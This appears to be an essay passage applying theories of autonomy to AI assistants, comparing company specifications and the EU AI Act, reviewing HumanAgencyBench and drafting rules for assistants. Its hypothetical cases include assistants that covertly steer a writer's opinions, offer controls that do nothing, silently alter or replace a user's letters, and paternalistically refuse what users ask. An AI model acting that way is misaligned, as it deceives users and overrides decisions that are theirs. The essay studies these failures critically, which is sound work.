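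Two of the HCI ideas therefore have no direct counterpart in Mackenzie's scheme. She doesn't require the feeling of having caused an event, and she rejects self-sufficiency as a condition of autonomy because relational theorists start from the fact that everyone is sometimes vulnerable and dependent. The two schemes are still close enough to support separating effective control from identity, since philosophers arrived at a similar division while arguing about marriage, slavery and medical consent. The comparison also suggests that the HCI scheme leaves out a person's standing to decide.

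Mackenzie's dimensions affect one another. Someone with few opportunities may stop imagining a different life, and someone whom others never take seriously may stop practising the skills needed to make choices. How much each dimension matters also depends on the setting. When a patient is deciding about surgery, the most important questions are whether she understands the choice, whether it reflects her values and whether she can answer for it. Mackenzie suggests that citizens of a democracy should have extensive opportunities but should only have to meet a low standard to count as self-governing.

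### How the cases come out

In the *false setting*, a user trusts a slider that does nothing. On most relational accounts this barely affects her autonomy, because her wish for fewer celebrity posts is her own and a social media feed is hardly a matter of basic importance. Mackenzie's idea of recognition supports a different complaint, that the company treats its users as people who needn't know whether their instructions have any effect.

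In the *lost skill* case, Friedman's view of independence is more helpful than her threshold. She defines independence as relatively low dependence in a particular respect. A woman with her own savings is financially independent even though she relies on a bank, farmers and her doctor. Friedman thinks such independence is worth seeking where dependence would expose someone to subordination or abuse. She quotes Onora O'Neill's point that people who need further loans to survive can't object much to their creditors' terms. A translator who could no longer work without one company's assistant would be in a similar position if the company raised its price. A retired teacher who had forgotten how to write formal letters but could use any of five assistants would not be.

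The *silent agent* acts as its user would have wished. Schiller and colleagues suggest that a user should be able to recognise her assistant's actions as things she would or could have done herself. That is a reasonable test of whether the results suit her, but the Deferential Wife's husband might pass it if he ordered her favourite dish without asking. Mackenzie and Benson would ask whether the user still regards these matters as hers to decide. Meyers would probably not mind much if the agent handled only appointments and prescriptions, but would object if it began to decide what sort of life the user led.

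Relational accounts help less than one might expect with the *steered writer*, whose assistant shifts her opinions unnoticed. The writer meets Benson's requirement despite the steering, because she feels competent to speak for herself. Oshana requires that a person set her own framework of values, but whether the writer did so is still the question. Meyers can at least say that the suggestions replaced some of her own self-discovery. Westlund offers the most practical test, which is to show the writer the arguments her assistant left out and see whether she takes them seriously. If she does, she is autonomous on this account even if she keeps her new opinion, though the test doesn't show whether the steering was fair.

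The *assisted decider*, who makes all her own decisions but relies on an assistant to carry them out, counts as autonomous on almost all of these accounts. Friedman, Meyers and Westlund judge her autonomy by how she forms and defends her commitments, which doesn't depend on whether she can dress herself. Benson would add that her helpers must not make her feel unfit to decide.

Mackenzie reports that Oshana's account denies self-government to people in relations of economic or psychological dependence. The assisted decider depends heavily on her assistant, but if it does what she says and she can replace it, she has the power that Oshana cares about, so her dependence doesn't rule out self-government. Jang and colleagues define dependence as having someone else dictate the terms, which supports this verdict. The verdict would change if a relative controlled her user account and could switch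 the assistant off during an argument, even if he never did so.

### The full deferrer

The *full deferrer*, who prefers the assistant's judgement to her own on every matter, resembles the Deferential Wife. But the wife puts her husband's interests above her own, while the deferrer may follow the assistant because she thinks it serves her interests better than she could. Hill's complaint that the wife undervalues herself therefore doesn't clearly apply to a deferrer who only wants better results, though it would apply to one who thought her own wishes too unimportant to consult. Babbitt's argument applies to both kinds of deferrer if a life of autonomy is in everyone's interests.

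Friedman could count the deferrer as autonomous, provided deference expresses what she most deeply cares about, but would rank her near the bottom of the scale. Meyers would judge her more harshly, because she makes neither small nor large decisions and gets no practice at either. *AI-Mediated Self* reports that HCI researchers also worry that automation reduces people's opportunities to exercise judgement and initiative.

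Westlund's verdict would depend on how the deferrer responds when a friend asks why she left her job. She would be answering for her commitment to defer if she explained why she relies on the assistant, admitted that it was wrong about her last job, and said why she still trusts it. If she only forwarded the question to the assistant and read out its reply, she would fail in much the same way as the wife.

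For Oshana, the main issue is who actually runs the deferrer's life. Formally the deferrer does, since she could stop deferring tomorrow, but if the assistant has chosen her home, job and friends for ten years, she may have no realistic way of taking over. Even before that point, she lives under another's direction, and Oshana thinks wanting this doesn't restore her autonomy. A defender of the deferrer could reply that she still has the power to take over, even if she chooses not to use it. Oshana's account is probably right about a deferrer who can't resume control, but less convincing about one who could do so within a week.

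### Whether an assistant can be a party to these relations

Relational theorists wrote about husbands, employers and governments, so it is unclear how much of what they say applies to software. The answer depends on what each theory requires of other people.

An assistant can affect the causes of autonomy. On Meyers's account, a tutoring program that helps a shy student trust her own reasoning strengthens her autonomy, whether or not the program has a mind. On some constitutive accounts, an assistant can also take autonomy away without being a person. Joseph Raz imagines a wild animal constantly hunting a woman on a desert island. She can't live autonomously because she has no real options beyond staying alive. If an animal can take away someone's autonomy, an assistant that controls someone's money and messages could too.

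Recognition is more difficult. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people with AI companions that act on their own, one participant said she had come to see Claude as her partner and built a file to record its desires, including ones it might never fulfil. Another connected an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. These people evidently recognise their companions as having lives and wishes, but Mackenzie's condition would require the companions to recognise them in return, which the examples don't show. A user may gain real and useful confidence from an assistant that treats her with respect. But an assistant can't give her social standing by being polite, because that standing also depends on whether her doctor, employer and family take her decisions seriously.

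Brian Earp and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, go further and argue that AI systems can occupy social roles, such as friend or colleague, with norms of conduct that depend on the role. They also point out that the company providing the assistant stands between it and the user and shapes their relationship. A person who depends on a human secretary can bargain with the secretary, but a person who depends on an AI assistant is dependent on its provider, which can change the terms for everyone at once. On Oshana's account, the relation of power that could deprive the user of autonomy is therefore the one with the company.

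Westlund's account raises less of a problem, because a person need only be ready to see herself as a "potential member" of a conversation in which people give and ask for reasons. Khader reads this as a disposition that doesn't require answering to any actual person, so a hermit could have it. An assistant can therefore help someone practise giving reasons by pressing her on why she wants to leave her job, but ignoring its questions doesn't show that she lacks autonomy. In a reply to critics, Westlund describes the failure of answerability as insensitivity to *legitimate* demands for justification, and an assistant probably isn't entitled to demand that its user justify herself.

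### Paternalism

Khader's main objection is to constitutive accounts such as Oshana's and Mackenzie's, which make decent social conditions part of autonomy. Oppressed people lack those conditions by definition, so on these accounts they are less autonomous than their oppressors. The usual reason for not interfering in someone's life is respect for her autonomy. If a poor woman has less autonomy than a rich man, officials have less reason to leave her alone, and they may even claim to increase her autonomy by forcing better options on her.

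Khader also thinks these accounts obscure what people lose through such interference. She imagines Lydia, a lawyer and woman of colour, who straightens her hair and raises objections indirectly because colleagues would otherwise see her as aggressive. The expectations are unjust, but meeting them helps her career, and she may have come to enjoy some of these practices. Removing them for the sake of her autonomy would take away something she values.

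An assistant could easily make this mistake. Suppose Lydia asks it to soften an email to a senior partner, and it tells her to stand up for herself and leaves the wording blunt. It would be asking her to act as though she worked in a fairer firm, and she would bear the consequences.

Mackenzie replies that a lack of opportunity or recognition is a reason to change institutions and support the person, not to override her decisions. Mackenzie's three dimensions of autonomy are meant to show what is missing. Khader answers that separating the dimensions isn't enough. If opportunities and self-governance are both parts of autonomy, Mackenzie must explain why a gain in one can't make up for a loss in the other, and any explanation will probably make self-governance the core of autonomy after all. This is a strong argument against combining the dimensions into one score, but a weaker one against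 using them as a checklist, because someone can notice that Lydia has too few options without concluding that her decisions deserve less respect.

Another defence of substantive accounts is that every theory of autonomy relies on values. Fabian Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance* (2015), points out that even Dworkin's procedural account excludes manipulation, which nobody can define without some view about how people should treat one another. "Critical reflection" also contains a standard that people can fail to meet. Freyenhagen thinks liberals should ask whether reasonable people could accept an account's values, rather than whether it contains any. By reasonable people he means those who are open to argument but may still disagree after long and free discussion.

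Freyenhagen argues that liberal societies already accept some limits on what people can autonomously choose. Several have capped interest rates on loans, and German law voids any agreement that restricts a worker's right to join a union. Other values, such as protecting people from poverty, could also explain these laws, and he concedes that real laws often leave the reason open. His argument also concerns the threshold at which adults gain full legal rights, so it doesn't justify grading how autonomous a particular person's life is.

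Freyenhagen answers the charge that any substantive account of autonomy is illiberal, but he doesn't answer Khader's complaint about inequality, because reasonable people could agree on a standard that in practice classed the poor as less autonomous. His examples do suggest a safer use of substantive values, since the values in them mainly limit what a lender or employer can enforce. Similarly, a society might refuse to enforce a contract that bound someone to follow an assistant's decisions for life, while leaving the full deferrer free to follow its advice for as long as she liked.

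### Verdicts by theory and case

In the table, "yes" means the person counts as autonomous. The last row gives the dimension most at risk, because Mackenzie's scheme doesn't produce a single verdict.

| Account | False setting | Lost skill | Silent agent | Steered writer | Assisted decider | Full deferrer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Small loss | Yes, if nothing subverted her decision | Yes, if she can change the arrangement | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if she still reviews her deference |
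| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes, if wholehearted | Yes, if wholehearted | Yes, if wholehearted | Yes | Yes, if wholehearted |
| Christman | Yes, but less free | Yes, if she would accept how she came to delegate | Yes | Depends on her reaction to learning what happened | Yes | Depends on how she came to defer |
| Friedman | Yes | Yes, if she endorses delegating | Yes, if she endorses the arrangement | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but to a low degree |
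| Meyers | Yes | Yes, unless she needed writing to reflect | Yes, if it leaves the large decisions to her | Less autonomous | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Benson | Yes | Yes, if she still trusts herself to decide | Yes, if she still trusts herself to decide | Yes | Yes, if she still trusts herself to decide | Depends on her sense of worth |
| Westlund | Yes | Yes, if she can answer for her letters | Yes, if she can answer for the arrangement | Yes, if she takes criticism seriously | Yes | Depends on whether she answers for herself |
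| Hill and Babbitt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the new opinion demeans her | Yes | Hill unclear, Babbitt no |
| Oshana | Trivial loss | Yes, while she has alternatives | Yes, if she can stop it | Unclear | Yes, while she controls the terms | Probably not |
| Mackenzie | Self-determination, slightly | Self-determination, if one supplier can dictate terms | Self-authorisation | Self-governance | Self-determination, if support lapses | All three |

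## Writing and testing a requirement that an assistant preserve autonomy

A developer who wants to protect the steered writer has to write a rule and test whether an assistant follows it, even if philosophers leave her case open. AI companies and legislators have written several rules about autonomy. Most protect effective control or identity, but few specify which.

### What current documents ask for

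Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and takes precedence over its other guidance and training. OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand what people intend and value as well as what they literally ask for. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the new definitions, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), compares the text with the previous version. The European Union has gone further and passed a law, the AI Act (2024),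 whose Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025.

| Document | What it asks for | Sense it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and voice disagreement openly | Effective control |
| Claude's constitution | Support reliance that the user would endorse on reflection | Self-sufficiency, if she wants it |
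| Claude's constitution | Don't influence people by exploiting weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning | Identity |
| Model Spec | Point out what a user may come to regret, but don't treat a guess about her eventual decision as her decision | Effective control and identity |
| Model Spec | Use past conversations to understand a request, but not to override its details | Effective control |
| Model Spec | Don't slant an answer towards what the user seems to want to hear | Identity |
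| Model Spec | Strengthen people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves" | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Don't use manipulative techniques that lead people into significantly harmful decisions | Identity |

The phrase "act for themselves" could mean acting without help, in which case an assistant should teach people to do things. It could also mean acting on their own behalf, in which case the assistant should carry out their decisions. An assistant that favoured teaching would serve a student well but would be useless to the assisted decider, who relies on it to carry out all her decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version that this one replaced, aimed to maximise users' autonomy where that was safe and feasible. It tied this aim to people's ability to customise the tool, which is mostly a matter of effective control.

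None of these passages addresses whether users feel in control. Rules about honesty would prohibit the false setting, because an assistant that claims to have changed its behaviour when it hasn't is saying something false, but they would allow the silent agent, which can be honest while its user feels like a bystander. OpenAI's guidance on communicating side effects comes closest, since it should help users follow what an agent has been doing. But OpenAI now lets users override that rule, a change Mowshowitz regrets. The change seems reasonable for trivial side effects, but less so for ones that a user can't undo.

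The documents also leave it unclear who may waive a protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can change. A student who switches off hints waives her own protection, but a shopping app that switched off the rule against slanted answers would waive its customers' protection, perhaps without their knowledge.

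The European ban covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead that person to a decision they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The steered writer probably falls outside the ban, because the slant may not have been deliberate and a new opinion about social media is hardly a significant harm. This limit is sensible for a law that carries fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A specification can be stricter, since the usual response to a breach is more training.

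Under a wider test in Claude's constitution, an influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong. This should rule out deliberate flattery, but it would miss a slant from the training data, because a model can't disclose a bias it has no record of.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't yet fully behave as the documents describe, so the documents are poor evidence of what assistants do. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

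### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt so far to measure this behaviour. It tests 25 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in the world, which covers some of what other writers call autonomy. It uses theories of agency to derive six things that a supportive assistant should do.

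For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored how well each one suited the test. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups by similarity and took one message from each group. Every model tested then replied to the same 500 messages per behaviour, 3,000 in total. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each listed fault it found.

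One imaginary user was a statistics student who wanted to know why a measure of fit called adjusted R-squared fell as she added variables. She asked the assistant to walk her through the problem without directly explaining it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment with random variables and asked guiding questions, and scored ten. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer. It lost seven points for giving a complete solution, five for leaving the student nothing to work out, four for asking no questions and two for giving no direction for future learning. These deductions total 18, so it received the minimum score of zero.

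| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | Effective control |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Holds an odd value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% | Identity |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% | Effective control and identity |
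| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% | Effective control and identity |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Self-sufficiency |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Invites the assistant to become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% | Self-sufficiency, loosely |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on Avoid Value Manipulation, where they averaged 25.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 for Meta's and 52.0 for xAI's. On Defer Important Decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent and xAI's 17.8. Sturgeon and colleagues note that xAI's Grok models did well on the four behaviours that tend to fit with following instructions, and worst on the two that most require pushing back. Anthropic's results may partly reflect a tendency to push back readily. An assistant with that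 tendency will hand a decision about quitting a job back to the user, but it may also argue with her about a harmless preference. This difference would not be visible in a single average, and the researchers advise against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard.

The scores are also old. The newest models tested, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. Earlier results are a poor guide to later models, even from the same company. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored between 89 and 94 per cent on Maintain Social Boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent. Anyone who wants to know how today's assistants behave would have to rerun the tests, using the code the researchers published.

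### How far to trust the AI judge

An AI model, o3, graded all of these replies, so the results depend on whether it graded them sensibly. Its grades changed little when the researchers reworded the introduction to the grading instructions or reordered the list of faults (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Three other models graded the replies of 20 of the assistants and ranked those assistants in nearly the same order as o3 did. This is some reassurance that o3 did not favour OpenAI's models, although all the judges used the same list of faults.

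o3 agreed only moderately with people. In the human study, 468 paid online workers graded 900 of the replies, with about five workers per reply. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the workers' average grade, and 0.320 between individual workers and the average of the others. So o3 predicted the group's view better than a typical worker did, but the workers agreed so little that their average is a weak standard. Sturgeon and colleagues inspected the disagreements and tended to side with o3, but their judgment carries limited weight because they wrote the criteria o3 was applying.

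Even perfect agreement would show only that people and models apply the criteria in the same way, not that the criteria measure autonomy. Some of the criteria depend on positions that philosophers still dispute. On Dworkin's account, for example, the full deferrer can be autonomous as long as she keeps reviewing her choice to defer, yet an assistant that does as she asks loses points on Defer Important Decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the test assumes current models shouldn't make such decisions after one short message. This is reasonable for a stranger who writes once, but less so for a user who has followed an assistant's advice for years and checked the results.

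The benchmark has no test for the sense of control. It also scores only the assistant's replies, not their effect on users. An assistant could ask excellent guiding questions and get full marks for Encourage Learning while its users skipped the questions and learned nothing. To measure learning, researchers would have to test the users, as Bastani and colleagues did with Turkish high-school students. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of this kind. They would also like tests of longer conversations, because every test in the benchmark consists of one message and one reply. If an assistant gradually changed a writer's taste through flattery, any single reply would show little sign of it.

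### How far the user takes part

Before writing a clause about control, a developer has to settle how much of each task the user will decide. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles that a user can have. Which role the user has depends on the agent's design as well as its capability, since even a very capable agent can be designed to stop and consult its user.

| User's role | What she does | What the agent does |
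|---|---|---|
| Operator | Makes the plan and approves every action | Looks up prices or suggests venues |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part | Books the venue while she writes to relatives |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, and can pause the work, but may have to ask for changes instead of making them | Plans and organises the event |
| Approver | Answers when the agent needs permission or is stuck | Does everything else |
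| Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent | Does everything |

The silent agent makes its user an observer, which she may like for buying groceries but not for deciding which cousins to invite. A specification should therefore assign a role to each kind of decision, and let the user change it, instead of setting one level for the whole assistant. The roles also affect self-sufficiency. The paper recommends the operator and collaborator roles for people building a skill, because people in those roles keep doing some of the work.

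The scheme conflates deciding with doing, so it is hard to place the assisted decider, who needs an operator's authority over the plan while the agent carries out every step. An assistant would fail her if its developer assumed that more work for the agent meant fewer decisions for the user. A specification should state separately who chooses what happens and who carries it out.

Being asked to approve something isn't enough for effective control either. In *When History Overrides Intent*, an assistant replaced the investors' cancellation letter with a suspension letter. The investors were approvers, and most of them sent the wrong letter. The paper that presents the five-level scheme proposes *autonomy certificates*, which an independent body would issue to tell developers and other agents how much an agent does by itself. A certificate for users would have to state both how often the agent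 asks for approval and what users can change.

### Four draft clauses

The clauses below protect the four things an assistant can erode separately. Each clause restricts the assistant or its developer, so a breach never gives anyone a reason to override the user. This avoids the paternalism Khader warned about.

For the sense of control:

> The assistant involves users in its work as much as they want, and tells them what it has done while they can still change it. It never offers controls or makes promises about its own behaviour that have no effect.

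An assistant would breach this clause if it promised to stop flattering a user but kept doing so, or if it kept working silently after a user complained of feeling like a bystander. Researchers could look for breaches by comparing users' ratings of how much they felt in control with a log of who did what.

A user may waive involvement, and many will, since approving routine bookings is tedious. She may also decline reports on small actions that are easy to reverse. But she can hardly waive the ban on fake controls in advance, because if she knew which of her controls were fake, they would no longer deceive her.

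For effective control:

> The assistant does what the user decides on matters that are hers to decide. It declines only for reasons in the specification, such as harm to others, and does so openly. Before the result takes effect, it tells her about any departure from her instruction that could matter to her.

Testers can check this by comparing requests with results. In Yang's test with the founder who kept a company private, the replies that withheld the email would breach the clause, because disagreeing with a business decision isn't a reason to refuse to announce it. An email that turned the decision into a pause or delay without telling the founder would also breach it.

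Testers should report hidden departures separately from open ones. Suppose an assistant departs from 30 of 1,000 instructions and discloses 24 of them. Its users can correct those 24 at once, but they may not discover the other 6 until after, for example, a letter has been sent. An assistant that departed 10 times and hid all 10 would have a lower total but be worse to rely on, because it hid more departures.

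Under this clause, a user may delegate any class of decisions as long as she can take them back. If she wants a restriction, such as a block on news sites, to stay in place even if she later changes her mind, she should set the terms for lifting it at the outset. Nobody else may waive the disclosure rule for her. An employer can limit what an assistant does at work, but shouldn't be able to have it misreport what it did.

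For self-sufficiency:

> When a user wants to learn or keep a skill, the assistant helps her do so. When people rely on the assistant for something important, its developer warns them before withdrawing or substantially changing it, and lets them take their settings and history elsewhere.

Only testing users without the assistant can show whether it meets the first part of the requirement, and these tests need a comparison group. Suppose people who draft with the assistant for six months fall from 70 to 62 on an unaided writing test, while similar people who write alone fall from 70 to 68. The assistant's effect is then a loss of about 6 points, since people lost 2 points without it. Random assignment would make the comparison much more convincing, since people who choose to delegate may already care less about writing.

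This protection should be off unless the user asks for it, because most people don't want to practise everything they delegate. The exception is a skill that other people's safety depends on. A doctor can't waive unaided practice on her patients' behalf, so her hospital should decide how much she needs. Notice of withdrawal should be on for all users, because it doesn't burden them and they often can't tell in advance how much they have come to depend on an assistant.

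For identity:

> The assistant does not change a user's beliefs or values using methods that would stop working, or that she would reject, if she understood them. When it chooses which considerations to present to her, it includes the strongest ones on each side or tells her that it has not.

The assistant that steered the writer breaches this clause even if no one intended the slant. Testers can catch some breaches from replies alone. They could ask the same question as two imaginary users with opposite opinions, then check whether each user gets the best case against her own view. An assistant would fail if it praised both opinions or if it gave both users the same one-sided list of arguments. A test for flattery alone would miss the second failure. Slow changes would show up only in a study that followed users and non-users for months. Researchers could then show participants the arguments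 the assistant had left out, to help distinguish persuasion they accept from steering they reject.

A user may knowingly ask for one-sided influence. Someone who wants to give up smoking can tell her assistant to argue against every cigarette, and a debater can ask for arguments only for the side she has to defend. But a user can't usefully agree to hidden influence in general, because hidden influence might be what led her to agree. This limit is supported by Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence, which also applies to the other waivers. If an assistant has talked a user into handing over her finances by exaggerating her mistakes, her consent doesn't count for much.

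The four clauses leave out the user's sense that she is entitled to decide, which Mackenzie calls self-authorisation. An assistant could follow every instruction, disclose every change and still make a user feel foolish each time she disagreed with it. The identity clause covers part of this, because exaggerating a user's incompetence changes her beliefs in a way that works only if she doesn't recognise the exaggeration. Accurate correction is harder to judge, because it can also make her less confident in unrelated decisions.

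These waiver rules also settle many conflicts between clauses. The user may give up involvement and practice, so when they conflict with speed or convenience, the assistant should follow her informed choice. Disclosure and freedom from hidden influence make that choice informed, so the assistant shouldn't trade them for anything else she wants.

### Confirmation prompts that add feeling but no control

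A developer might respond to complaints about agents that act silently by making its assistant ask permission for every action. The user might feel more involved when she has to approve requests all day, but the prompts give her control only if she reads them and her answer changes what happens.

Testers can check the second condition by answering "no" to a prompt. If the assistant goes ahead anyway, or proposes the same action again in different words, the prompt is a false setting. The first condition depends on how many prompts there are. Suppose an assistant takes 40 actions a day, 4 of which are hard to undo, and one of those 4 is a mistake. If it asks about all 40, the user reads one prompt in ten and has a 10 per cent chance of catching the mistake. If it asks only about the 4 that are hard to undo, she reads three in four, and her chance rises to 75 per cent.

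These numbers are invented and depend on the assistant being able to tell which actions are hard to undo. If the probability that it fails to flag the mistaken action is *m*, her chance of catching the mistake is 0.75(1 − *m*). On these figures, asking about everything, which gives her a 10 per cent chance, is safer only if *m* is above about 0.87.

On a procedural account such as Dworkin's, prompts matter when they give the user an occasion to reflect on something she cares about and the power to act on the result. A prompt she approves in half a second gives her neither. But if she has thought about the arrangement and likes approving things, she should be able to have that preference met. Relational accounts focus on what the prompts are about. Oshana would ask whether the user has power over matters of basic importance, and forty questions about calendar entries don't give her any. Meyers's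 work suggests that such questions also don't make up for never asking her about the direction of her life. For Mackenzie, asking someone a question can express respect for her standing to decide, but it only appears to do so if her answer changes nothing.

The assistant should therefore ask before taking actions that are important or hard to reverse, and list its other actions where the user can find them. If she still feels like a bystander, it could ask her once a day what she wants done. If she wants more prompts, it should provide them and make clear which ones let her change what it does by answering "no".

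### Teaching a user who wants the job done

HumanAgencyBench avoids this conflict because the imaginary users in Encourage Learning have asked for guidance, so an assistant that teaches them is doing what they want. The choice is harder when an accounts clerk needs a spreadsheet formula ten minutes before a deadline but, if simply given it, would have to ask for help again next week.

The assistant should write the formula. Refusing would breach the clause on effective control to protect a skill that she hasn't asked it to protect. The assistant can add a line on how the formula works, which she is free to ignore, and offer to teach her when she has time. If she declines, it should stop offering. This changes if she has told it that she wants to learn, though even then she should be able to make an exception.

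Claude's constitution also makes the acceptability of a user's reliance depend largely on whether, on reflection, she would endorse it. But an assistant has to guess what she would endorse, and it might conclude that everyone would, on reflection, prefer to understand spreadsheets. OpenAI's Spec usefully limits this guessing by telling the model not to treat its prediction of what a user will decide as a decision she has already made.

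Procedural accounts support writing the formula for the clerk as long as nothing has subverted her decision to delegate. On Christman's test, she would probably accept how she came to delegate if she had considered the time it would save. She might not if the assistant had put the full answer one click away and the explanation five clicks away.

On relational accounts of autonomy, an assistant has more reason to mention that it can teach some users than others. By Friedman's standard, a translator who can work with only one company's assistant needs independence more than a clerk with helpful colleagues does. The assistant therefore has reason to tell the translator about the risk of depending on one supplier, and perhaps to suggest a second. This doesn't justify withholding her translation, since she would be the one harmed by the missed deadline.

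### Questioning a value the user endorses

Suppose a user loves palindromes and has two job offers, one paying $95,000 and the other $78,887. She asks for help accepting the lower offer because its salary is a palindrome. This invented case resembles the tests for Avoid Value Manipulation, in which Sturgeon and colleagues used strange values so that models wouldn't object on moral grounds. An assistant scores well if it accepts the user's value and helps her act on it, and loses points if it steers her towards the higher salary.

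But an assistant can mention the money without steering her. It might point out that the choice will cost her $16,113 a year before tax, and then write the acceptance letter. OpenAI's Spec supports this approach. For example, if a user may regret sending an angry email, the model should raise that concern and help the user reflect, but leave the decision to them. Anthropic's low score could come from useful reminders, real pressure or both, and someone would have to read the replies to find out. A better test would give one score for a reminder followed by help and another for a lecture followed by a letter she didn't ask for.

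On a procedural account, the assistant should not object to the user's value itself. It may check whether she knows the facts and has thought about them, because ignorance can undermine her reflection. Dworkin's account doesn't require her to reflect each time, so if she settled the matter years ago, one reminder is enough.

Strongly substantive accounts of autonomy would allow an assistant to intervene more. Imagine that Hill's Deferential Wife asks an assistant to write her resignation letter because her husband wants to move for his career. Hill thinks she fails to treat herself as his equal, so he might want someone to ask what she would prefer. A good friend might well ask, but an assistant knows far less than a friend, since it sees only the request. Many people who move for a partner's job have discussed it as equals and will get their turn later. If the assistant challenged every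 user who made such a request, it would offend most of them to reach the few who defer as she does.

Westlund's account suggests a more modest approach, in which the assistant could ask whether she would like to talk the move through before it writes the letter. The question gives her a chance to state her reasons, and she can decline it without penalty. Benson's example of the doctor's wife is a reason not to press the point, since repeated challenges might make the user doubt that she is fit to choose. Signs of coercion would change the advice. If she wrote that her husband would hurt her unless she resigned, the assistant should ask whether she is safe and tell her where she can get help, because the decision may not be her own.

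In ordinary cases, the assistant should state any important fact the user seems to have missed, ask at most one question, and do what she asks. A test of this rule needs at least two turns. After the assistant raises its concern, the imaginary user replies that she has thought about it and wants to go ahead. The assistant passes if it then writes the letter she asked for, without weakening it, and doesn't raise the matter again unless she does or the facts change.
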